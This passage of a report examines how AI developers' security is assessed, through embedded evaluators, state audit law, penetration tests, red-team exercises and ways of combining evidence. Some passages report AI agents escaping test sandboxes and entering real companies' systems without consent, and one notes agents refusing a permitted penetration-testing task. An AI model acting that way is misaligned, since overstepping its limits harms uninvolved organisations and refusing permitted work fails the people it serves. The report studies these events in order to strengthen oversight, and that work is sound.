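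Evaluators gained deeper access in the autumn of 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding independent evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Anthropic started first. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It named SecureBio, which works on biological security, and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators.

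According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), six METR staff received company computers, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's risk evaluators use. Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

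METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information than those in the lowest and can publish freely. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, carries out narrower reviews and needs approval to publish. Readers told that "independent evaluators" examined Anthropic therefore need to know which tier those evaluators were in.

METR's arrangement gives its staff far more direct evidence than AAL-1 requires. But someone who studies alignment risk would not normally check who can copy the weights or whether a data centre's locks work. Unless METR chooses to examine those controls, its reports will be much better evidence of how Anthropic's models behave than of how well the company resists theft. The reports may still help with one security problem, AI agents that exceed their permissions.

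OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, as the first phase of its own programme. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post from 28 November, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge because they do not provide employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House accord it signed in September. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, and suspects that the company is retreating from Altman's stronger promise. It may be too early to tell, since a first phase can lead to deeper access.

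### What laws and the White House accord require

*Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hunton, describes Illinois Senate Bill 315 as the first US law to require yearly independent audits of AI developers' safety practices. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill in July 2026. The audits start in 2028 and apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations.

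The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each developer to publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls in detail.

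But the law sets no minimum level of security and doesn't specify which attackers developers must defend against. A developer whose framework is designed to stop criminals could follow it, pass the audit and remain vulnerable to a state. The section on weights also doesn't cover customer data or research methods. The audit will be most useful for finding out whether companies do what they have promised.

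The public may learn little about the security findings. The developer has to publish a summary and a copy of the report within 30 days, but it can remove material to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy.

Penalties are low for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) reports that only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, and that fines are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The maximum for a first violation is about the price of one AAL-2 audit. Publicity may do more than the fine to make a developer comply. The law lets the state agency accept compliance with federal standards that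 are at least as strict, so federal rules could eventually replace the Illinois requirements.

The EU AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to protect the models and their physical infrastructure adequately. The code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 gives companies a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance. Signatories must specify which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. This is closer to RAND's approach than SOC 2 is, because it starts from an attacker. The code also calls for independent outside evaluation of models, with some exceptions, but it does not require a yearly outside audit of company security like the one in Illinois. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers and fine them under the Act itself.

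The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to four layers of oversight. The companies run controls on their models, an internal team checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee receives the reports and oversees repairs.

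This gives the internal and external auditors separate jobs, and both can report to the board committee as well as to the executives whose work they criticise. But the accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Desai adds that it does not define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. The controls listed in the accord also concern the models' capabilities and alignment, and whether they break into other systems, so an evaluator could assess all of them without examining how easily a thief could copy the weights.

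### Objections and proposed remedies

The company being audited usually pays the auditor, who may fear losing the contract after a harsh report. The Illinois law forbids either party to have a financial interest in the other and bans payment that depends on the result. These rules remove the most obvious conflicts, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to prevent this, disclosure of financial relationships, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. At AAL-3, someone other than the company would have to pay the auditor.

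Even an embedded evaluator that takes no money from the company depends on its continued cooperation. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* raises the question of how independent METR's staff can be while they work inside the company. The right to publish without approval partly addresses this, because readers would notice if METR complained about removals or stopped publishing. Brundage and colleagues also want a public body that supervises auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. Such a body would give auditors a reason to resist pressure from their clients, but it would take time to build.

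Another objection is that audits turn into checklists, and a team can tick every item while missing a danger that nobody thought to list. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their methods and widen the scope when they find a problem. The technology industry group TechNet raised the opposite objection to the Illinois bill. Its representative argued that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work.

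Didech's reply addresses the supply of auditors but not TechNet's point about standards. Two competent auditors may disagree about whether a developer's controls are adequate if nobody has defined "adequate". A fixed set of minimum tests would help customers compare one developer's audit with another's, and auditors could still investigate further.

Even an excellent auditor may have too little time to review a whole company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer. He expects the volume of internal documents to consume most of METR's capacity and leave some areas unreviewed. His criticism applies more strongly to a verdict on the whole company than to individual findings. If the six people discover that an emergency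 account bypasses the approval rule, that finding is sound even if they left many other documents unread. But if they find no problems, readers need to know which areas they reviewed.

Findings also go out of date, and a yearly audit could leave a change made in February unexamined until the following January. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is becoming an embedded evaluator itself, but the incident's timing supports its argument.

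Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it when those conditions change. A finding about two-person approval might lapse as soon as the developer moves its weights to another cloud provider. Auditors would repeat deep reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance, conduct new ones after major releases or incidents, and use automated monitoring for settings that change daily.

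Giving auditors more access creates more opportunities for leaks. The Illinois law allows developers to make auditors read material on the premises and to restrict notes and copies. According to Clubic, Anthropic generally withholds details of model architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it can share them after internal approval when the need is great enough. METR's embedded team has signed binding agreements and keeps its work from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, or using AI to summarise it.

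These precautions can weaken the evidence. An auditor who cannot keep a copy of a log cannot recheck it later, and a second auditor cannot review the first one's work. A summary is useful only if the auditor can trust the person or tool that produced it. Giving auditors company-issued computers weakens the evidence less, because they can read sensitive files that stay on the developer's network. The auditors' accounts still give an attacker another way into the network, so the developer has to limit and log their access as it would for any employee.

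## What does controlled testing add?

An auditor can establish that staff followed the approval rule for copying model weights in every record checked, but an attacker won't follow the rule and may never touch the approval system. In a controlled test, testers imitate that attacker, perhaps by going through a backup server or an administrator's account. If they reach the weights, the defences have failed, even if the records show full compliance. Testers may also fail to reach the weights at a company whose staff often ignore the rule, because they never came across one of the lapses.

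The testers' target should be a dummy file, because copying the real weights would create another copy for the developer to track and protect.

### Four kinds of test

| Test | Starting access | Goal | Who knows | What a success shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | The open internet or an ordinary account, often with some documentation | Find as many usable flaws as possible in the agreed systems | Managers and usually the security staff | The flaws exist, and an attacker with similar access could use them | These testers found no way in during the time they had |
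| Red-team exercise | Usually only what any outsider has | Reach one target, such as the dummy file, without anyone noticing | A few managers, but not the security staff | A path to the target exists, and staff missed the attack or reacted too late | The defences or the staff stopped this team on the paths it tried |
| Simulated-insider exercise | An employee's or contractor's account and laptop | Find out how far that access reaches | A few managers, sometimes the security staff | One bribed employee or stolen login could do the same damage | This team could not get further from that role |
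| Bug bounty | Whatever customers or the public have | Report flaws in return for payment | Everyone, because the company publishes the rules | The reported flaw exists | Little, because few reports may mean few flaws, low rewards or few people looking |

Penetration testers look for many flaws and don't need to hide, while a red team needs only one path but has to stay unnoticed, so a red-team exercise also tests detection. Suppose a red team gets into a developer's network on Monday, the monitoring software raises an alert on Wednesday, and the team copies the dummy file on Friday. Nobody reads the alert until the following week. The developer learns that its barriers failed, its monitoring software worked and its staff responded too slowly. If the security staff had known about the exercise, they would probably have watched for the alert, and the developer would not have discovered the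 delay.

In a simulated-insider exercise, testers assume that somebody will eventually trick or bribe an employee, so they can spend all their time on the internal barriers, which matter most for model weights. The exercise can also start from a contractor's account, an approach that might have revealed the kind of weakness that let an unauthorised group use Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026.

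Bug bounties run all year and attract people with very different skills, but they mostly cover public products. An outsider looking for a reward cannot lawfully test the system that approves requests to copy model weights unless the developer allows it.

### Permission, scope and stop rules

Testers need written permission from whoever has authority over each system they will touch, which may include a cloud provider. Without it, their actions could be a crime. They also need a list of systems and dates, a list of forbidden actions, and rules about who can stop the test.

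*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes such rules in detail. Ten security professionals and several AI agents searched for flaws in a large research university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines and was in use throughout the test.

The university's published disclosure policy legally protected testers who followed it and banned excessively disruptive or destructive actions. Testing was limited to 12 sections of the network, which excluded outside vendors and cloud providers. Testers could report that a destructive action was possible but could not carry it out. If an action seemed more likely to cause harm than to be useful, they had to pause and ask first.

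The AI agents had closer supervision. A researcher watched each session in real time and could end the agent's program, shut down its machine or cut its network connection. A member of the university's IT staff separately monitored the network. The researchers saw no agent or person leave the agreed scope. Testers were asked on the report form to list anything they had left behind, such as a test account, so that staff could remove it. The university fixed every flaw before the researchers published.

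An AI developer would have to restrict access to the findings more tightly, because a list of unfixed ways to reach the weights would be very useful to a thief. Only the people making the repairs need the full details. The developer should also have the testers try again after the repairs, since a fix may close one path and leave a similar one open.

Many of these rules make a test safer by removing options that a real attacker would have. In the university study, for example, testers were not allowed to deceive staff, although attackers often begin that way. When testers fail, readers therefore need to know what the rules prohibited.

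### What the testers found at the university

Each professional received $2,000 and an account with a student's permissions, and could actively work for up to ten hours over four days of access. Together, the ten professionals found 49 distinct flaws that the researchers confirmed. Individual totals ranged from 3 to 13, and everyone found at least one critical flaw that gave control of a system.

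The university already scanned its systems for known flaws every month and set deadlines for fixing them. An auditor could have confirmed that both controls were in place and in use, but the network still contained critical flaws that any of these ten people could find within ten hours.

Lin and colleagues also compared the professionals with AI agents, including two versions of their own system, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model divides the work among other models, and a separate step checks each finding before submission. The researchers scored every confirmed flaw for its severity and for the skill needed to find and exploit it.

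| Tester | Reports submitted | Reports confirmed | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several companies' models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, a simpler research agent, with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
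| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals. The ranking depends partly on the scoring, which rewards difficult work more than ordinary penetration testing does. If the scoring had counted only severity, a different professional would have come first, and ARTEMIS would still have been second. Three other agents found nothing, because two refused the task and one stalled early.

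People and agents also missed different vulnerabilities. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to control a Windows machine through a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS found only when the researchers gave it hints. But both versions of ARTEMIS got into an older server that the professionals abandoned because their browsers refused to open its page. A developer would probably find more vulnerabilities by splitting its budget between people and agents than by spending it all on either.

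Agents make it cheaper to repeat a test. The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour to run and the better-performing version $59, compared with about $60 for a professional. Somebody still has to check the results, since five of the eleven reports from the GPT-5 version were wrong or duplicates. All these agents used models from 2025, so their results are a poor guide to what agents with newer models can do.

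The study provides less evidence about how hard it would be to attack the university unnoticed, because the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. Ten hours is also short for a penetration test, which usually lasts one or two weeks. The sample was too small for firm statistical comparisons.

### How many flaws did everyone miss?

Most of the ten professionals found the same two flaws, but most of the other 47 flaws had only one or two finders each. The individual results add up to 69 confirmed reports. At least six people found each of the two common flaws, which accounts for at least 12 reports and leaves at most 57 for the other 47 flaws. If each report described one flaw, at least 37 flaws had a single finder.

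The most productive professionals each found only 13 of the 49 flaws, or about 27%. A client who hired just one of the ten would have missed at least 36 that the others found. An eleventh professional would probably have found new flaws, since more than half of the 69 reports described something nobody else had reported.

Overlap between testers can also give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. In an invented example, two teams separately test the same system. Team A finds 12 flaws and Team B finds 10, with 6 in common, so together they have found 16. Team B found 6 of Team A's 12, or half. If Team B found half of all the flaws in the system, its 10 flaws are half of the total:

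Estimated total = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

The estimate is therefore 20 flaws, of which 4 have not been found. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

The calculation assumes that the two teams work independently, that the system stays the same, and that every flaw is equally easy to find. The last assumption is almost never true. Both teams tend to find the obvious flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the total look smaller than it is. Teams that use the same scanning software or had the same training will also overlap more and tend to miss the same flaws.

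The error can be large. Suppose the system has 40 flaws. Each team has a 75% chance of finding each of the 10 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 30 hard ones. On average, each team would find 10 or 11 flaws, with about 6 in common. The formula would then give a total of about 19, less than half the true number. Flaws that neither team could find, such as one in a system outside the scope, would not affect the estimate.

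The estimate can also be too high. If the teams divide the network between them, they will find few of the same flaws, even if together they find nearly all of them. Chance also has a large effect with numbers this small. If the teams had found 4 flaws in common instead of 6, the estimated total would have been 30, and with 8 it would have been 15. If the teams worked separately, an assessor should treat an estimate of four unseen flaws as a sign that some remain and as a probable minimum.

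### What five failed campaigns establish

Finding every flaw matters less to a customer who only wants to know whether somebody could steal the weights. In another invented example, a developer commissions five red-team campaigns against the dummy file, and all five fail. If each campaign had the same chance *p* of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of five failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)^5. The 95% upper bound follows in the same way as for the auditor's sample of records:

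(1 − *p*)^5 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

After five failed campaigns, the results are still just compatible with a 45% chance that the next one succeeds. The true chance may be far lower, but five campaigns are too few to show it. The developer would need 29 failures in a row to lower that upper limit to 10%, and 59 to lower it to 5%.

Few developers could run 29 comparable campaigns. If each took a month, the series would last almost two and a half years. In that time the developer would replace software, hire staff and move data, so the early campaigns would have tested a system that no longer existed. It is also hard to keep the campaigns independent. If one team keeps trying the same approach, its five attempts are closer to one long campaign than to five separate ones, so the real bound would be higher than 45%.

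A single success is much more informative than a failure. If the third team copies the dummy file, the developer knows that a path exists and can close it. But the developer can't count the two earlier failures as evidence that the path was difficult, because those teams may have looked elsewhere.

### Testers with two weeks, attackers with years

The 45% bound applies only to attackers who resemble the testers. A two-week test by four people takes about 320 working hours. RAND's SL4 is meant to stop attackers with 100 people working for a year, or roughly 180,000 hours, and SL5 is meant to stop attackers with far more.

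A patient attacker can also wait for a mistake. Suppose, as an invented example, that each week there is a 1% chance that an opening appears, perhaps because an administrator turns off a barrier during repairs. A two-week test would have about a 2% chance of coinciding with an opening, while an attacker who watched for two years would have about a 65% chance. A competent test could therefore miss a weakness that a state would eventually use.

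States can also use methods that no contract would allow. They can bribe or threaten employees, place a recruit in the company, or break into a supplier that never agreed to a test. They may also know of software flaws that nobody else has found. Longer tests by better teams would reduce the difference in time and skill between testers and states, but the developer would still have no direct evidence about these methods.

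Testers can reply that a head start makes up for some of the missing time. The outside team that RAND asks for at SL3 starts with credentials and design details that an attacker might need months to obtain. Its failure is therefore more reassuring than that of a team that started from the public internet. A time limit also doesn't weaken the evidence from a successful attack, because a state could presumably do whatever four people did in two weeks.

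Lin and colleagues defend tests on live networks as more realistic than the usual benchmarks for hacking skill, which mostly use isolated puzzles or known flaws. In most real breaches, attackers combine weaknesses in a working network. Cheaper AI agents could also let a developer test all year instead of for two weeks, which would improve its chances of catching a temporary weakness but wouldn't help against bribery.

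Some evaluators of AI models said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that they sometimes had days instead of weeks to test before a release. They often had to share a single connection with other testers and soon reached its usage limits. Such constraints would also weaken a test of a company's network. Finding no problems in three days is weaker evidence than finding none in three weeks, so a test report should state how many hours the testers worked and what held them up.

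### Securing the testers' access

Giving testers a head start, like giving auditors deep access, creates more accounts and documents for a real attacker to steal. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, examined a closely related problem, the access that outside evaluators get to unreleased or closed AI models. Its paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts.

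They found no shared international standard for granting this access. Companies decided case by case, and their security requirements were inconsistent. The EU's code of practice asks developers to give evaluators "sufficient access", but nobody has defined how much that is. Developers restrict access because they fear theft, so evaluators lack the information they need to do useful work.

Hurel and colleagues rated how much each type of access could contribute to each of several risks, including model theft, tampering, stolen credentials and access that continues after the work ends. Every type carried some risk. Permission to change a model's internal workings was the most dangerous, because an attacker could use it to remove safeguards or plant a hidden function. Sending a model questions and reading its answers was among the least dangerous.

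Two of the ratings are especially relevant to penetration tests of a developer's network, because a test produces both an account on the infrastructure and a report of weaknesses. Access to computing infrastructure received a high rating for stolen credentials and for lingering access, which is hardest to detect and revoke there. Evaluation results received a high rating for accidental exposure, although their overall risk was low.

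Meta's LLaMA model leaked in 2023 after Meta gave it to approved outside researchers without adequate restrictions on copying. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes an alternative in which evaluators can run any process on a model without being able to copy its weights.

Many of the remedies that Hurel and colleagues propose are ordinary security measures. Evaluators would sign in with hardware keys, their credentials would expire automatically, and the developer would log their sessions and look for dormant accounts. The developer would also check the evaluator's security before granting access. The developer would be responsible for all the technical controls, and both sides would share responsibility for the contractual ones, such as a duty to report a breach.

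These are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative. Some of the threats are hypothetical, partly because companies disclose few incidents. Google, which develops models that such evaluators test, supported the project. The recommendation that access should expire automatically is still easy to accept, because automatic expiry takes little effort and removes accounts that nobody needs any more.

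Tlaie and Farrell preferred evaluations on the developer's premises, where evaluators are less exposed to remote attacks, but judged them infeasible in 2025. METR's team began working with Anthropic's computers and office space in 2026, so at least one developer has found a way to do it. A red team simulating an outside attack would still have to connect from outside.

### Evaluations that reached real companies

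In 2026, several evaluations caused the kind of harm that test safeguards are supposed to prevent. To measure how well AI models could hack, evaluators set them tasks in simulated networks. Some models then entered the systems of real organisations that had not agreed to take part.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three such cases. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the test systems connected, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026). Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it builds into its released models, as is normal in such tests.

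The earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic discovered them only in July, when it reviewed 141,006 test sessions after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. It suspended all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, had identified the three cases by the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. Two of the organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

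In the university study, researchers and IT staff watched the agents as they worked and could cut the connection at once. At Irregular, Anthropic relied on a network barrier that didn't exist, and nobody noticed for months. A sentence in a model's instructions can't replace the barrier and may make matters worse, because a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation has less reason to treat a real company's server as out of bounds.

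Morris, in *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, writes that configuration errors at Irregular also let Meta's models reach outside systems. Irregular reported a similar mistake to OpenAI as well. A testing company that works for several developers is a shared supplier, so an assessor should examine its security along with the developers' own. In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment that was meant to be isolated.

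Anthropic arranged for METR to investigate its incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period in question. Anthropic chose how to search its own records, so this wider access may help METR find cases that the first search missed.

Experts cited by Morris recommend keeping test systems physically disconnected from the internet and from a company's working systems. That would prevent accidents like those at Irregular, but a model without a connection may not show everything it can do. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access and later found the agents had taken unauthorised actions in the real world. It is now reviewing that approach. OpenAI is considering criteria for when outside testers must stop an evaluation.

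Tests of the developer's own network can rarely run on disconnected systems, because the testers need the live ones. An AI agent used in such a test therefore needs technical limits on where it can connect, a person watching it, and a way to cut its access immediately.

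## Can internal and external evidence be combined?

Internal and external evidence can support the same conclusion when both bear on one specific claim, such as "a contractor's account cannot reach the model weights". A single security score for the whole company is much harder to justify, because a scan of its mail servers and an audit of its storage logs concern different things. Before combining the evidence, an assessor has to decide which claim each piece supports.

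### A claim for each route to the weights

The claim "the weights are protected" is too broad to check. A thief might go through a public server, an employee's login, a backup, the cloud company or a contractor, and evidence about one route may not apply to the others. The assessor can write a separate claim for each route, attach the available evidence to it, and record what would overturn it. The assessor also has to name the attacker. In this invented example, the attacker is a crime syndicate of the kind that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop.

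| Route | Claim | External evidence | Internal evidence | What would overturn the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public servers | No server on the internet has a path to the weights | Scan for open services and leaked keys | Network settings; penetration test | A leaked key that opens the weight store |
| Staff logins | No employee can copy the weights alone | Published approval policy | Storage logs matched with approvals | One copy without two approvals |
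| Backups | Nobody can read a backup without a separately held key | None | List of backups; an attempt to open one | A readable backup |
| Cloud company | The host's staff cannot read the weights | Domain records that identify the host | The host's audit report; records of who holds the keys | A host account that can decrypt the files |
| Contractors | No contractor's account reaches the weights | Publicly named partners | Permission lists; simulated-insider exercise | A test account that reaches the dummy file |

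Engineers combine evidence in an assurance case, a written argument that connects a broad claim about a system to narrower claims, and those to evidence. The nuclear and rail industries have long used this method, which they call a "safety case". In the 1990s, Tim Kelly and colleagues at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation, which presents the argument as a diagram so that readers can find any claim unsupported by evidence.

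Recording in advance what would overturn a claim makes it harder to explain away a bad result. If the auditor finds a copy with only one approval, the claim about staff logins has failed as written, even if the copy was made in an emergency. The developer can propose a narrower claim that allows for emergencies, and readers can judge whether the weights would still be protected with that exception.

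People writing an assurance case can also end up defending a conclusion that everyone already believes. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and missed the dangers they were supposed to find. A developer that writes its own case is also tempted to assume its conclusion, so someone who doesn't work for the developer should look for flaws in the argument.

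The list of routes may also be incomplete. A case written in 2024 could easily have left out the developer's own AI agents, which have since broken out of test environments. The assessor should therefore treat the list's completeness as another claim that needs evidence. A red team that chooses its own path may find a route that nobody listed.

### Why an average misleads

Suppose the assessor scores each route from 0 to 100 for how well the developer has blocked it. Public servers, staff logins, backups and the cloud company score 90 each, and contractors score 10. The average is a respectable 74, but a thief who finds the contractors' accounts can take the weights without facing the other defences. If the developer raised the four good scores to 100, the average would rise to 82 and the theft would be just as easy.

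The lowest score is a better summary of how well the weights are protected, but a mistake in measuring one route could then determine the whole result. It helps to publish every route's score and name the weakest. An average makes more sense for an insurer covering five unrelated systems, because each can cause its own loss and the insurer cares about the total.

Barriers along a single route combine differently, since a thief has to get past all of them. If two barriers each stop 90% of attempts and fail independently, only 1% of attempts succeed. But if both depend on the same administrator's password, they may fail together, and as many as 10% could succeed. The assessor therefore needs to know how strong each barrier is and what dependencies they share.

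### How much should each piece of evidence count?

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence makes no difference. To update a belief, the assessor multiplies the odds by the ratio:

Odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

An invented example tests the claim that a crime syndicate would probably fail to copy a developer's weights. It has 1,000 developers for which the claim is true and 1,000 for which it is false. The table shows how many in each group would produce each result.

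| Result | Claim true | Claim false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean external scan | 550 | 500 | 1.1 |
| Clean audit | 800 | 200 | 4 |
| Failed red-team attempt | 900 | 300 | 3 |
| Clean audit and failed attempt, if independent | 720 | 60 | 12 |
| Clean audit and failed attempt, if both used the same incomplete system list | 720 | 144 | 5 |

The assessor starts with even odds, 1 to 1, which is a probability of 50%. If the three results are independent, the odds become:

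1 × 1.1 × 4 × 3 = 13.2, and 13.2 / (13.2 + 1) ≈ 93%

Independence here means that, among the vulnerable developers, those that pass the audit are no more likely than the others to withstand the red team. That fails if the auditor and the testers both worked from a list of systems that the company supplied. When the list leaves out a poorly defended server, neither of them looks at it, and the developer passes both checks for the same reason. The number of vulnerable developers that pass both rises from 60 to 144, and the joint ratio falls from 12 to 5:

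1 × 1.1 × 5 = 5.5, and 5.5 / (5.5 + 1) ≈ 85%

The probability that the claim is false has risen from about 7% to about 15%, although every result is the same as before. An assessor who counted the audit and the test as separate confirmations would be overconfident.

The result also depends on the starting probability. An assessor who began at 20% would end at 77% if the results were independent and 58% if the audit and the test shared the incomplete list. The scan hardly matters in either case, and removing it would lower the original 93% by less than one percentage point. The scan's ratio could be much higher for a different claim, such as whether strangers can open customers' uploaded files.

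Nobody has measured these ratios for AI developers, so an assessor would have to estimate them, and a result such as 93% can look more exact than it is. The estimates are still useful if the assessor publishes them, because a reader who would give the audit a ratio of 2 instead of 4 can redo the calculation and get 87%.

The 93% would also apply to only one claim. If the assessor reached 93% for each of the five routes, and weaknesses on different routes were unrelated, the probability that all five claims were true would be 0.93^5, or about 70%.

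### What outside discovery and internal records do for each other

Outside discovery is a good way to check a company's list of its systems, because it doesn't depend on the company. Suppose a developer gives its auditor a list of 40 storage systems, and a search of public certificate records turns up a 41st under the name of an old project. The auditor can then examine that system and has a reason to ask what else is missing from the list.

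A scan can therefore contribute more to an assessment than its own ratio of 1.1 suggests. If a thorough outside search finds nothing missing from the list, treating the audit and the test as separate evidence becomes more reasonable. Both could still have missed a system with no public trace, such as a server on an isolated network.

Scans can also show how staff apply a policy. *Can scanning technologies predict claims?* (2023), a study by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re (which arranges insurance for insurers), recommends using scans to complement questionnaires for this reason. A company may truthfully report that it has a rule to install security updates within two weeks, while its public servers run software that is months out of date.

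Internal records, in turn, can show who owns a system that appears in a scan. Gallagher Re found that scanning companies mostly could not match web addresses to company names automatically, and that insurers were slow to ask applicants for their web addresses. A list of domains from the company would remove much of the guesswork, but the assessor should still search for any it forgot.

Internal records can also show whether an outside finding matters. For the leaked token that Wiz found, an inventory would show the value of the private models it gave access to, and access logs might show whether anyone else had used the token. The developer could share both privately with an assessor.

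### When the evidence conflicts

Suppose an auditor reports that all of a developer's file stores are private, and a scan then finds one that anyone can read. The assessor should first check whether both results cover the same system and date. If the audit ended in June and the scan ran in August, both may be correct, and a record of configuration changes should show when the store became public.

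If the dates match, one result is wrong. The scan may have found a decoy or somebody else's store, or the auditor may have missed a real one. The assessor should look for a record that would help distinguish these explanations, such as the cloud bill, which would show whether the developer pays for the store. A manager's assurance that the store is a decoy is not enough to close the finding.

If nobody can settle a conflict between internal and external evidence in time, the assessor should mark the claim as unresolved and state which record would settle it. Averaging the two into a "medium" score would be a mistake, because that score would describe neither possibility.

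Some pieces of evidence only appear to conflict. A clean scan does not contradict an auditor who finds unapproved copies of the weights, because the scan could not have detected them. A successful red-team attack is also compatible with hundreds of clean approval records, but no number of clean records can outweigh the attack until the developer closes the route the testers used and they fail to use it again.

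Resolving a conflict can change other conclusions. If the public file store is real and the auditor's list omits it, every finding that relied on the list becomes less certain. The auditor should correct the list and repeat the affected checks before anyone relies on the rest of the report.

### Does combined evidence predict losses better?

Insurers are well placed to test this because they can have application forms, scan results and loss records for the same companies. Most academic studies lack some of this information. Edwards and colleagues, for example, had no evidence about internal controls.

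Gallagher Re's 2023 study used Bitsight's external ratings, basic company facts and insurance claims over 18 months. The researchers trained their model on 70% of the data and tested it on the rest. Scans were good at identifying the fifth of companies most likely to make a claim, but hardly distinguished among the others. Revenue and industry predicted claims better than any signal from the scans. Many of the 22 signals overlapped, so most added nothing once the model included the others.

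Gallagher Re's *Scanning the Horizon* (2024) repeated the work with more than 62,000 companies in 67 countries and over 1,000 claims. It compared the fifth of companies the model rated worst with the fifth it rated best.

| Information in the model | How many times more likely the worst fifth were to have a claim |
|---|---|
| External scans alone | 3.17 |
| External scans, revenue, industry, location and the policy's payout limit | 6.93 |

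The model using both the scan and company facts ranked companies more accurately than models using either alone. But the company facts were not evidence about internal controls, so the study shows the value of combining a scan with ordinary business information, which an AI developer's customers can often find without an audit.

Most companies in the worst fifth still made no claim. Even if 1,000 of the roughly 12,400 companies in that group had each made one claim, about 92% would have made none. Gallagher Re estimated that insurers could have cut claims as a share of premiums by about 16% by refusing to insure the worst fifth. It sells insurers tools based on this work, so it benefits from favourable results.

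Marsh McLennan, a large insurance broker and consultancy, has studied internal controls more directly. It compared thousands of organisations' answers to a security questionnaire with insurance claims, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025). Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* reports that organisations that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event. Rehearsals mainly help after an attack has begun, so part of the difference may come from stopping small incidents before they become expensive. Organisations that rehearse may also be more careful in general.

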